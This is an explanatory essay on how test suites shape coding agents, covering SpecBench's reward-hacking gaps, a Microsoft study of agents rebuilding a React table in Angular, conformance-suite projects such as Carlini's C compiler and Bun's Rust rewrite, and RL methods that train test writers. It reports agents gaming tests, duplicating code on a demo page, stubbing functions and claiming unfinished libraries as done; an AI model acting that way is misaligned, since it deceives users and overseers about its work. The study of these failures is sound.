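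In an earlier study, described in the paper's appendix, agents optimised existing code for 100 steps. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, they tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the held-out score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. On ten ALE-Bench problems, such as packing and scheduling, the visible score came from a few test cases and the held-out score from the full set. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the held-out score didn't. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. On KernelBench, the gap between the visible and held-out success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

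The KernelBench hacking figure probably includes some real improvements. If a kernel takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that saving, and the study would then count the improvement as hacking.

The researchers also tried having the model review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the score. When they triggered a review after each new best score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Random reviews on KernelBench helped when they followed 15% of steps, but not 10% or 20%, which suggests much of the variation was due to chance.

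### Exploitation or inability?

A positive gap can come from ordinary mistakes as well as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because a program that meets the specification would pass both suites. That is true, but the gap doesn't show why a program falls short. Suppose each feature works in 90% of the situations where a test uses it, and failures are independent. Tests of one feature then pass 90% of the time, and tests that need four features pass $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. The gap is 24 points even though the agent hasn't exploited the tests.

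The held-out tests also cover more than combinations. On the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover language features such as pointers and control flow. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would score only about 80% on the held-out tests. A compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision lost most of its points this way. A small gap between visible and held-out scores can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

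Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, features that worked separately failed when combined, or the program didn't handle unusual cases. They say the SQL failure was not deliberate. "Gap" is a better name for what SpecBench measures than "reward hacking", which suits the lookup table.

SpecBench gives every agent visible tests, so it can't show whether those tests cause the faults. That would require comparing agents that have visible tests with agents that don't.

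### A perfect score from the wrong code

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) made that comparison on one task in *Building to the Test*. The Microsoft researchers asked agents to take a data table written in one web framework, React, and rebuild it in another, Angular. The table had sorting, row selection and resizable columns, and its original code served as the specification. The researchers explicitly asked for a library of reusable components and ruled out a single demonstration page.

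The suite has 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. For example, a test might click a heading and check the order of the rows. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests run on a demo page that is supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests could run them and see their names and results, but not read their code.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with two models. Each model made three attempts in each of three conditions: without the tests; with the tests and an instruction to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal"; and with the tests but without that instruction. The researchers then checked whether the demo page used four parts of each library (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation). In the table, a part counts as bypassed if the demo page had its own version of the code, even if the library also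 had one.

| Access to the tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: parts bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: parts bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one Opus run whose demo page used the library, the number of resizing tests passed fell from 29 to 17. In a GPT-5.5 run whose demo page had its own copy of the code, all 29 still passed. The same was true in all 12 cases where the demo page duplicated working library code. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its final message to the user listed reusable table components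 as finished.

### Why the two failures differ

Without the tests, an agent had to decide when the library was finished. Most wrote small tests of their own, which didn't exercise the table in a browser, and stopped with between 33 and 74 behaviours missing or wrong. One Opus run considered a browser test but decided that its existing tests were enough, and it failed 33 of the 222 tests. But because these agents had no demo page to satisfy, they put their code in the library.

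With access to the tests, the agents could see what was missing and kept working longer. Opus spent between 65 and 221 minutes on each run, compared with 17 to 27 without the tests, and ran the suite dozens of times. But each failure appeared on the demo page, and an agent could fix it with code there just as well as with code in the library. The tests checked what the table did but not where the code was. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

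Agents with access to the tests also left out other work that the suite didn't check. All three Opus runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and at least ten files of the agent's own tests. None of the six runs with access did, even when the library itself was sound.

One GPT-5.5 run had access to the tests but never ran them. It produced a real library that passed 161 tests, much like the runs without access. Ma and colleagues infer that using the tests, not merely having them, leads an agent to build only to them. This is plausible but rests on one run of about nine minutes, in which the agent may simply have done less work.

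The bypassed libraries count as reward hacking, which doesn't require faulty tests. The researchers don't use the term because the tests are accurate and a correct library would pass them all. It is harder to tell whether the agents knew they were falling short. Some of their plans suggest they deliberately aimed at the tests, but their final messages described libraries that didn't exist or that nothing used, as if they hadn't noticed.

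The study is small, with one task, two models and 18 runs. Removing the warning also changed other instructions, so we can't attribute the four parts that Opus bypassed only in that condition to the missing warning alone. The agents working without tests made no demo pages, so their scores depend on pages the researchers wrote afterwards. One of these pages supplied some navigation that the library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the run's score from 170 to 148. Similar remaining errors could shift a score by up to eight tests, which is too few to explain the difference from 222.

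Visible tests improved the table's behavior, and in four of the six Opus runs with access to the tests, the library worked and did all the audited work on the page. More browser tests of the same kind would not have helped in the runs that bypassed the library, because a duplicate implementation on the demo page could pass those too. A check that installs the library in a page the agent didn't write would have caught the problem. Ma and colleagues had already built such pages to score the runs without tests.

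## What does a conformance suite give a coding agent, and what does it miss?

SpecBench gives agents a few dozen visible tests for a large program. Some kinds of software have a conformance suite with thousands of tests, which check whether any implementation follows a published standard or matches an established program. Agents have recently used such suites to build a C compiler and several parsers for web pages, and a similar suite to rewrite a JavaScript runtime. The agents ran visible tests as they wrote the code, and these projects involved no training.

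A project's own tests often depend on how its code is organised, as with the pylint test that imports a helper function by name. A conformance suite has to work with implementations that are organised differently, so it has to test behaviour that the standard describes. The suite is also usually written before the agent starts, so the agent's mistakes don't influence the tests.

### Two suites for the web

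Test262 is the official conformance suite for JavaScript. It is meant to cover every observable behaviour in the language's standards, and in October 2017 it had more than 29,000 test files. According to Pennisi's *Just Call Me Johnny 262-Seed*, many of the projects that run JavaScript in browsers, on servers and in embedded systems use the suite to check that they run it correctly.

Each test runs in a fresh environment, usually once in JavaScript's normal mode and once in strict mode, which turns some tolerated mistakes into errors. A test normally passes if it finishes without an uncaught error. A negative test passes only if a specified type of error occurs at a specified stage. One negative test consists only of the line `unresolvable;`, which refers to a variable that doesn't exist. The engine must raise a `ReferenceError` when it runs the line, so it fails if it raises no error, raises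 another type of error, or reports the error while still parsing the file.

Test262 tests rejection of invalid programs in detail, but its rules don't set a standard for speed or security. Asynchronous tests need a time limit, which each implementer chooses. Implementations without the optional internationalisation features skip the tests for them, so two implementations' pass rates may be based on different numbers of tests. Tests marked as non-deterministic can pass without running all their checks. Mozilla keeps a copy of Test262 alongside a separate folder of its own JavaScript tests for Firefox.

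The html5lib-tests suite covers HTML, the language of web pages. It has thousands of tests for the tokenizer, which splits a page into tags and text, and the tree builder, which arranges them into a nested structure. Browsers have to display broken pages, so the standard specifies what a parser should produce from invalid input instead of requiring the parser to reject it. One test input is `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes the bold text while a paragraph inside it is still open, then closes italic text that it never opened. A conforming parser has to build the one tree that the standard prescribes for this input.

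### How tests guided sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes the work, which took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Each ran in an endless loop, in which it claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work and merged its changes with the others'.

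Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected existing compiler suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this. He also kept test output to a few lines, because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at once. A fast option ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same, so the agent could recognise when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples.

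When many separate tests fail, agents can easily work in parallel, each fixing a different one. After the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent moved on to compiling a different open-source project, such as SQLite or Redis. This is a common way to judge compilers. *Finding links between gcc source code and the C Standard* (2025) notes that standards bodies once offered validation services, which weren't commercially viable, and that compiling large amounts of open-source code has become an effective measure of correctness.

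The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it was effectively one enormous test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the script recompiled some of Claude's share with GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

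The finished compiler could build Linux for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including the GCC torture suite, which has more than 900 difficult C programs. But Carlini reports that it still called GCC to produce the 16-bit code Linux needs to start on x86 processors, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke something else.

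### How SpecBench scored the compiler

Zhao and colleagues later tested Claude's compiler on SpecBench's C compiler task. It passed 45 of the 46 visible tests (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 held-out tests (83.3%).

The held-out score is too high because 150 of the 299 tests come from the GCC torture suite, which the agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap between visible and held-out scores would then be 31 percentage points instead of the reported 14.5.

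Most of the 50 failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted. Zhao and colleagues report a pass rate of over 97% on valid programs. If this rate applies to all 238 valid programs in the held-out suite, the compiler failed at most seven of those tests and at least 43 of the 61 tests of invalid programs. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a `break` statement outside any loop, and text assigned to a variable for decimal numbers. A programmer who made one of these mistakes would get a compiled program instead of an error message.

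The agents could leave out much of the error checking without failing any of these tests, because the torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, and the open-source projects and the Linux kernel are also meant to compile. Zhao and colleagues say that standard compiler suites don't test error detection, but Test262 shows that a language's conformance suite can. A script could also have tested it by giving GCC and the agents' compiler the same faulty programs and reporting any that only GCC rejected.

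Zhao and colleagues' description of how Claude built the compiler differs from Carlini's in several ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Carlini |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 186,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| GCC torture suite | Passes every test | Passes 99% |
| Guided by | The torture suite alone | Several suites, open-source projects and the Linux kernel |
| Human role | Continuous supervision | No active intervention |

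The first two differences may have an innocent explanation. Carlini planned to have Claude keep changing the compiler after his post, and a later version could well be longer and pass more tests.

The disagreement about supervision matters more, because Zhao and colleagues use the compiler as evidence that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. Carlini chose the goals, designed the tests and watched for mistakes, but he presents the project as an experiment in working without a human operator. The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is a fair summary. The compiler is better evidence of what autonomous agents do when a person designs their tests than of what they do under careful human guidance.

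Zhao and colleagues also compare the 14.5-point gap for Carlini's project with a median gap of 55 points for agents using the AIDE search method on the same task. SpecBench's searches usually lasted two to four hours, while Carlini's 16 agents worked for two weeks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a large test suite from the effect of much more work.

### Wrong results from valid programs

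The compiler had other serious faults besides accepting invalid code. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, tested it with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his group that generate random C programs. They are used to find miscompilations, in which the compiler accepts a valid program but silently turns it into one that behaves wrongly. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith can't, so testers compile each Csmith program in two ways, for example with two different compilers, and compare the results.

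In earlier results posted on its GitHub page, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Its pass rate of over 97% on SpecBench's valid programs therefore overstates how well it handles C in general.

Many of the bugs involved mixing types of numbers. Unsigned numbers in C can't be negative, so a 32-bit `-8u` wraps around to 4,294,967,288. The compiler could treat it as −8 instead. Regehr compares such bugs to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC.

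Regehr cut each failing YARPGen program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex, which fixed the bug and added a test for it. Codex could also use GCC and LLVM as reference compilers. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no miscompilations. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{200{,}000} = 0.0015\%$$

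With 95% confidence, the fixed compiler fails on fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 programs of the kind each tool generates. It may fail more often on other programs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding any. A generator can stop finding bugs because it never generates the kinds of program that would expose the rest.

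Regehr's results are encouraging in that 11 fixes were enough for the programs that these two tools generate. The agents could have produced a compiler so specialised for its original tests that it would need a complete redesign to handle other C programs. Established compilers have had miscompilations too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported that every compiler they tested with Csmith silently produced wrong code for some valid input. According to Regehr, though, random testing of production compilers mostly finds bugs in their optimizers, which do much more complicated work than Claude's compiler attempts.

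### One HTML suite, several parsers

Emil Stenström writes in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that he chose to build an HTML parser partly because html5lib-tests already existed. The agents' first parser passed less than 1% of the tests. Over a couple of months of his spare time, they raised this to 100%, threw the code away, and reached 100% again using html5ever, an existing Rust parser, as a guide. Stenström made the high-level design decisions, reviewed the code and committed every change himself, although he says he still doesn't understand all the algorithms. None of the other parsers he tested passed 90% of the suite, and html5lib, the reference implementation, passed 88%.

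The suite did not reward speed, so a parser could pass every test and still be slow. The first version was three times slower than html5lib, and the second was also slower. To speed up the parser, Stenström gave the agents a tool for finding slow code and a benchmark of 100,000 popular web pages.

Stenström also used the suite to decide what code to remove. He measured which lines the tests executed and told an agent to delete the rest, which cut the tree builder from 786 lines to 453 and made it faster. This is safe only if the suite covers every required behaviour. He worried that he had removed too much, so he had the agent generate broken web pages at random, and some of them broke the parser. He doesn't say whether the deletions caused these failures. The agent fixed each fault and added a test for it, and three million random pages then caused no crashes. However, a check for crashes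 can't detect a parser that builds the wrong tree without crashing.

Other developers then reused the suite in new languages. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (2025), Simon Willison describes a JavaScript version that passes 9,200 of the tests and took 4.5 hours and very little of his attention. Kyle Howells used Claude to write a Swift version that passes the whole suite, but he reports in *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* that random testing still found crashes and that making it fast took separate work. *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) gives Howells's timings for several parsers, which ranged from 303 milliseconds for html5ever to 4,189 for JustHTML. Some of that difference comes from the programming languages, but it still shows that a conformance score is a poor guide to speed.

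JustHTML has also had security problems, mostly in features that html5lib-tests doesn't cover, such as removing dangerous content from untrusted pages and converting pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. GitLab's *GHSA-3rcm-vjrc-p45j* (2026) describes how content that was safe in HTML output could become active HTML again in the Markdown version. OSV's *CVE-2026-5388* (2026) lists several other ways around the protection, depending on the settings, and rates the set as critical. Many of the later problems affected only custom settings, and the project found some of them in its own security review. A parser can therefore build the right tree for every page in the suite and still come with faults like these.

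### Rewriting Bun

Some projects' own tests can serve the same purpose as a conformance suite. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig code, but its tests were in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. The same tests could therefore check a version of Bun written in any language against the old program's behaviour.

Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how agents translated Bun into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model worked at once. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code after it passed the tests on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this isn't an independent account.

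The suite was only one part of the process. Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert common patterns from Zig to Rust. Two reviewing agents checked each change for faults without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught some bugs in code that had compiled without errors, including one that freed the same memory twice. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days, checked that the tests were really running, and changed the instructions when the work went wrong. At one point, agents responded to compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders.

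Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (features that stopped working), all of which the suite missed. Sumner says the team has since fixed them. In one case, the old program could track 8.4 million file names, but the new one stopped at 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Evidently no test used that many, so a stress test might have caught it. Another regression came from a line that updated information inside a check. Rust removes that type of check from the version users receive, so the update happened only in the developers' version.

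Tests written for one program can also be too strict, because they can turn that program's limits into requirements for its replacement. One of Bun's tests reads a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting to make sure that the program doesn't crash. The test expects an error because the old parser ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack space, so it read the file successfully and failed the test, which is a false negative.

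After merging the code, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuous random testing of Bun's parsers. After 100 billion runs, the random testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review before accepting.

### Choosing and supplementing a suite

Thousands of small tests make a good target because an agent can tell which behaviour is wrong, and several agents can work on different failures. Tests based on a standard are also less likely to reproduce one program's accidental limits. The suite must include invalid inputs, each with either a required error or, as in HTML, a required result.

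These projects can't show how much the suites contributed, because none included an attempt at the same task without one. The agents also had other sources of correct behaviour. Bun's agents translated existing code, the JavaScript parser copied JustHTML, and JustHTML's second version drew on html5ever. Carlini's agents had GCC, and Regehr notes that models' training data includes many C compilers. Agents may do much worse with a new standard that has a good test suite but no existing implementation.

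A developer can hold back part of a public suite to check whether an agent has built something more general than the tests require. If Carlini had hidden a random fifth of the torture suite, a compiler that had memorised the remaining tests would have failed most of the hidden ones. But the hidden tests, like the rest, would all have been valid programs, so they couldn't have revealed the missing error checks. To find a category that the whole suite omits, the developer has to list the standard's requirements or compare the program with another implementation on inputs from outside the suite.

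Speed, capacity and security each need their own checks. A speed test needs a time limit on realistic work, and a capacity test needs inputs at least as large as users will supply. Fuzzing finds crashes but can miss an unsafe result such as JustHTML's Markdown output, so people also need to work out what an attacker might try. Developers can turn each fault they find into a test, as Stenström and Regehr did, so that later changes don't bring it back.

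## What changes when the test set grows?

A suite grows when developers add a test for each fault they find or when users ask for new features. Some training methods also have a model write new tests throughout the run. New tests can catch mistakes the old ones missed, but they change what a score means, and some are wrong.

### A lower score without a worse program

Suppose a project passes 900 of its 1,000 tests, or 90%. Its developers add 200 tests, and the program now passes 50 more than before. The score falls to 950 of 1,200, or 79.2%. This total is the same whether or not the program has lost any old features:

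| | Old tests passed | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing broke | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 950 of 1,200 (79.2%) |
| 80 old tests broke | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 950 of 1,200 (79.2%) |

Separate scores for old and new tests show the difference.

The denominator matters most when an agent can add tests to the suite that grades it. Suppose its program passes 900 of 1,000 tests. New tests raise the share passed only if the program passes more than 90% of them, so an agent rewarded by that share loses reward by adding hard tests, even ones that reveal real faults. Rewarding the number of passes removes that penalty, but the agent could then more than double its reward by adding 1,000 trivial tests, which would also raise the share to 95%. As with skipped and deleted tests, the remedy is to grade the program on a list of tests that the agent can't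 change.

Benchmark maintainers need a way to add tests without making old scores useless. They can keep a core set of tests that never changes, so that readers can compare scores from different years. They can put later tests into numbered versions and publish each score with its version number. To compare an older system with a new one, they then have to rerun the older system on the latest version.

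Browser makers share web-platform-tests, a test suite that developers add to all year. For the annual Interop project, they agree on a list of tests from that suite and score every browser on those tests, so a browser's Interop score doesn't fall just because the suite has grown.

In GRPO, changing the total number of tests does little harm as long as the trainer grades every attempt in a group on the same tests. But the average reward becomes harder to interpret, because adding harder tests can lower it even if the model is improving.

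### Which old tests to keep

Three recent benchmarks have agents extend their own programs again and again while the tests accumulate. They measure finished systems and involve no training.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At first the tool handles only Python, and later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent gets its own earlier code and a new description, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. All tests from earlier checkpoints stay in the suite, which works only if new requirements don't contradict old ones.

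*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes contradictory requirements on purpose. Each of its 26 tasks (227 rounds in total) has at least one round that corrects an earlier requirement and one that conflicts with an earlier requirement. The suite at each round covers every requirement that still applies. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a commentary on the benchmark, describes a task to write a tool that builds software in several parts. In round 1, the other parts must keep building if one fails. In round 5, the user wants the tool to stop starting new parts after a failure, with an option to restore the old behaviour. The suite keeps its earlier tests of features such as caching but has new versions of the failure tests. People wrote these suites, and two reviewers checked that each test follows from a current requirement.

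*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to generate the tests. The agent builds a web server that stores records, such as users with names and balances. The agent then receives up to 100 requests to modify the server, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field or deleting a type of record. For each request, the benchmark applies the same changes to a formal description of the server and generates a new test suite from it. If a request deletes a field, the new suite has no tests for that field. Nobody has to decide which tests to keep, but the method works only for software that a formal description can cover completely.

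| | SlopCodeBench | EvoCode-Bench | StaminaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests | All stay | Stay while the requirement applies | Generated again each turn |
| After a failure | The agent continues | The attempt ends | The attempt ends, unless the agent may retry |
| Best result | GPT 5.5 passes every test at 14.8% of checkpoints | Opus 4.7 earns 54.0% of the credit, using the best of four attempts per round | GLM-5 passes 6.2 turns on average without feedback |

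The results aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

### New features or broken old ones?

Orlanski and colleagues scored GPT 5.5's code at 196 checkpoints. It passed every test, old and new, at 29 of them (14.8%). It passed every new test at 55 (28.1%), and every new test of core functionality at 131 (66.8%). The code failed at least one new test at 141 checkpoints, far more than the 26 where it failed only old tests. But those 26 were almost half of the 55 checkpoints where it passed every new test.

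Not all of those 26 checkpoints involve breakage. The agent continues after a failure, so an unrepaired mistake at checkpoint 2 also counts against it at every later checkpoint. Counting breakage requires each test's history, because the agent has broken something only if a test passed at the previous checkpoint and fails now.

In EvoCode-Bench, an agent reaches a new round only after passing every test in the previous one. If an unchanged old test then fails, the agent must have just broken something. Shen and colleagues sorted the failed rounds by cause. In each group of agents, 87% to 90% of failures came from missing a current requirement. Among the strongest agents, breaking a working feature accounted for 18.2% of failures in later rounds. Among middling agents, 28.6% of failures involved old behaviour that a later request had replaced. Since these shares can add up to more than 100%,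 they probably use different denominators, and only the order of the causes is reliable. That order contradicts *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, which calls breakage of old features the real bottleneck.

Agents had more trouble with changes to earlier requirements than with new ones. Of the early rounds, they passed 43.2% of those that only extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected an earlier requirement, and 25.0% of those that conflicted with one. The difference shrank in later rounds.

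### Why scores fall from round to round

The average EvoCode-Bench score across 13 agents fell from 46.7% in the first round to 26.9% in the third, 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. Much of this drop occurs because an attempt ends at its first failure and scores zero in every later round. All the tasks have at least five rounds, so the first three figures cover the same tasks. Of the attempts that succeeded in round 1, 58% survived through round 3, and 79% of those survived through round 5. The remaining attempts therefore became more likely to continue, probably because weaker agents and harder tasks had already dropped out.

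Shen and colleagues also had agents start each round from a reference solution's code instead of their own. Their score in this setup stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, while the main score kept falling. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to problems that had built up in the agents' own code, but a gap like this doesn't show that an agent's own code is harder to extend. An agent that passes 55% of rounds no matter whose code it starts from would pass five in a row only about 5% of the time, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$.

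A second comparison may be more informative. Of the rounds that agents failed when working on their own code, they solved 57.0% when starting from the reference code. At round 1, where both versions start from the same code, the figure was 15.0%, which suggests how much is due to chance. By round 7 it was 59.0%. This is good evidence that problems accumulate in the agents' code if the figure covers only rounds they attempted. If it also covers rounds they never reached, 59.0% is close to the ordinary pass rate from reference code and is weak evidence about the agents' own code.

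The choice of score also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when it started from reference code, at 78.9%, but third when it had to build on its own work, at 44.0%. Opus 4.7 ranked first in the second setting, at 54.0%.

### What feedback adds

Without feedback, GLM-5 passed an average of 4.5 turns in StaminaBench when it ran in OpenCode, a program that gives a model its tools and manages its conversation. When Sobal and colleagues gave it detailed error messages and up to two retries per turn, the average rose to 57.0. When the feedback revealed only that some test had failed, the average was 10.7. The model could evidently fix most of its mistakes when the feedback described them. In many cases, its code didn't follow written instructions, for example by accepting an empty value in a field that doesn't allow one.

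Detailed feedback makes the tests visible to the agent, so the 57.0 result depends on both the agent and the suite. A user with less thorough tests should expect fewer correct turns. Building to the tests is less of a problem here than for the Angular library in Ma and colleagues' study, because these tests come from a complete description of what the server should do.

The figures are imprecise. Each average covers 20 scenarios, and repeated runs differed by up to six or seven turns. Sobal and colleagues tested only open models because of the cost. They estimated that one set of runs with GPT-5.5 would cost roughly $22,700.

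### Accumulating tests don't keep code tidy

A growing suite checks that old features still work, but it doesn't check whether the code is easy to change. Orlanski and colleagues measured this separately. They weight each function based on its length and the number of paths through it, then calculate the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. They call this share erosion. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 in 473 human projects, and it rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

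The researchers expected untidy code to make later changes harder, but their experiment gives little support for this. When they told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Problems with three to eight checkpoints may be too short for tidier code to help.

### One model writes the code and the tests

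Some training methods use new tests to keep up with the mistakes a model is currently making. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests. Their method, CURE, starts from problems that already have trusted tests and repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests for a problem.
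2. The trainer runs every program on every test, new and trusted.
3. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. The new tests don't affect it.
4. The trainer treats programs that pass all the trusted tests as correct and the others as wrong. A new test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A new test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.
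5. The optimizer updates the model on the programs and then on the tests.

Consider the median task again, with one correct program and three that return the item in the middle position. If the trusted tests identify the correct one, four possible new tests earn these rewards:

| New test | Correct program | Three wrong programs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] → 2 | passes | pass | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 | passes | fail | +3 |
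| [1, 2, 3, 4] → 3 | fails | pass | −3 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] → 25 | fails | fail | 0 |

A test that contains the same mistake as the programs gets the largest penalty. A test that rejects every program gets no more reward than a trivial test.

Wang and colleagues derive this rule from the use of generated tests to choose the best of several programs. Let $p$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $a$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $b$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and no wrong one. The difference between a correct program's chance of passing a generated test and a wrong program's is then

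$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b$$

This is Youden's index, $J$, for one generated test. If $\mu$ is positive, choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes more reliable as the number of tests grows. For example, suppose only 30% of the tests are right and wrong programs pass 40% of those. If wrong programs also pass 20% of the wrong tests, $\mu$ is 0.04, just above zero. If they pass 30%, $\mu$ is −0.03, and adding tests makes the choice less reliable. So this method can work even when many tests are wrong, provided wrong programs seldom pass those tests.

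The size of $\mu$ matters as well as its sign. Under Wang and colleagues' approximate bound, a correct program outscores a wrong one with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The bound reaches 95% with about 96 tests if $\mu$ is 0.5, but needs about 15,000 if $\mu$ is 0.04.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the share of correct programs rose by 5.3. They also trained another model with tests from a smaller CURE model as the only reward, and its gains over 150 steps were similar to those from trusted tests.

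### Two models compete

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models against each other, one to write tests and the other to write programs. Their method, UTRL, uses a reference solution for each problem instead of trusted tests:

1. The test writer produces a suite, and the code writer produces several programs.
2. The trainer runs the reference solution on the suite and sets aside any test that it fails.
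3. The test writer's main reward is the share of the programs that fail at least one remaining test. If four of six programs fail, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67.
4. A second reward is the number of valid tests divided by the suite's size or by a chosen minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum is ten, a suite with one trivial valid test earns only 0.1 instead of 1.
5. After training the test writer for a while, the trainer switches to the code writer, whose reward is the share of valid tests that its programs pass. The whole cycle then repeats.

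The main reward in the first cycle levelled off after about 50 steps. When the researchers updated the code writer and resumed training the test writer, this reward dropped from 0.626 to 0.375, then climbed to 0.447. It dropped because the code writer had improved, not because the test writer had become worse. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because a correct program passes every valid test. If 30% of the programs are correct, the reward can't exceed 0.7. A third cycle brought no notable improvement.

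The code writer and the test writer both started from Qwen3-4B. The trained code writer solved 15.3% of held-out contest problems, compared with 15.9% after training on the tests that came with the dataset, TACO, and under 12% after training on tests from GPT-4o. When the researchers used tests to choose among 32 programs from another model, the chosen program was correct 14.9% of the time with the trained test writer's tests, 13.3% with GPT-4.1's and about 20% with TACO's. He and colleagues found TACO's tests unreliable, so these accuracy figures may contain errors too.

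Lee and colleagues also trained CURE's base model on the same number of problems from the same source and compared the two methods' tests. Selecting programs with UTRL's tests yielded a correct one 14.1% of the time, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. This doesn't show that competition works better than cooperation, because UTRL also differs in using reference solutions and in rewarding a whole suite of tests rather than one test at a time.

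### Tests aimed at one faulty program

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the test writer both the problem and a faulty program, and has it write one test to expose the fault. The test writer earns one reward for giving the right output, a second for making the program fail, and a third for using the required format. It can earn the second only if the output is right.

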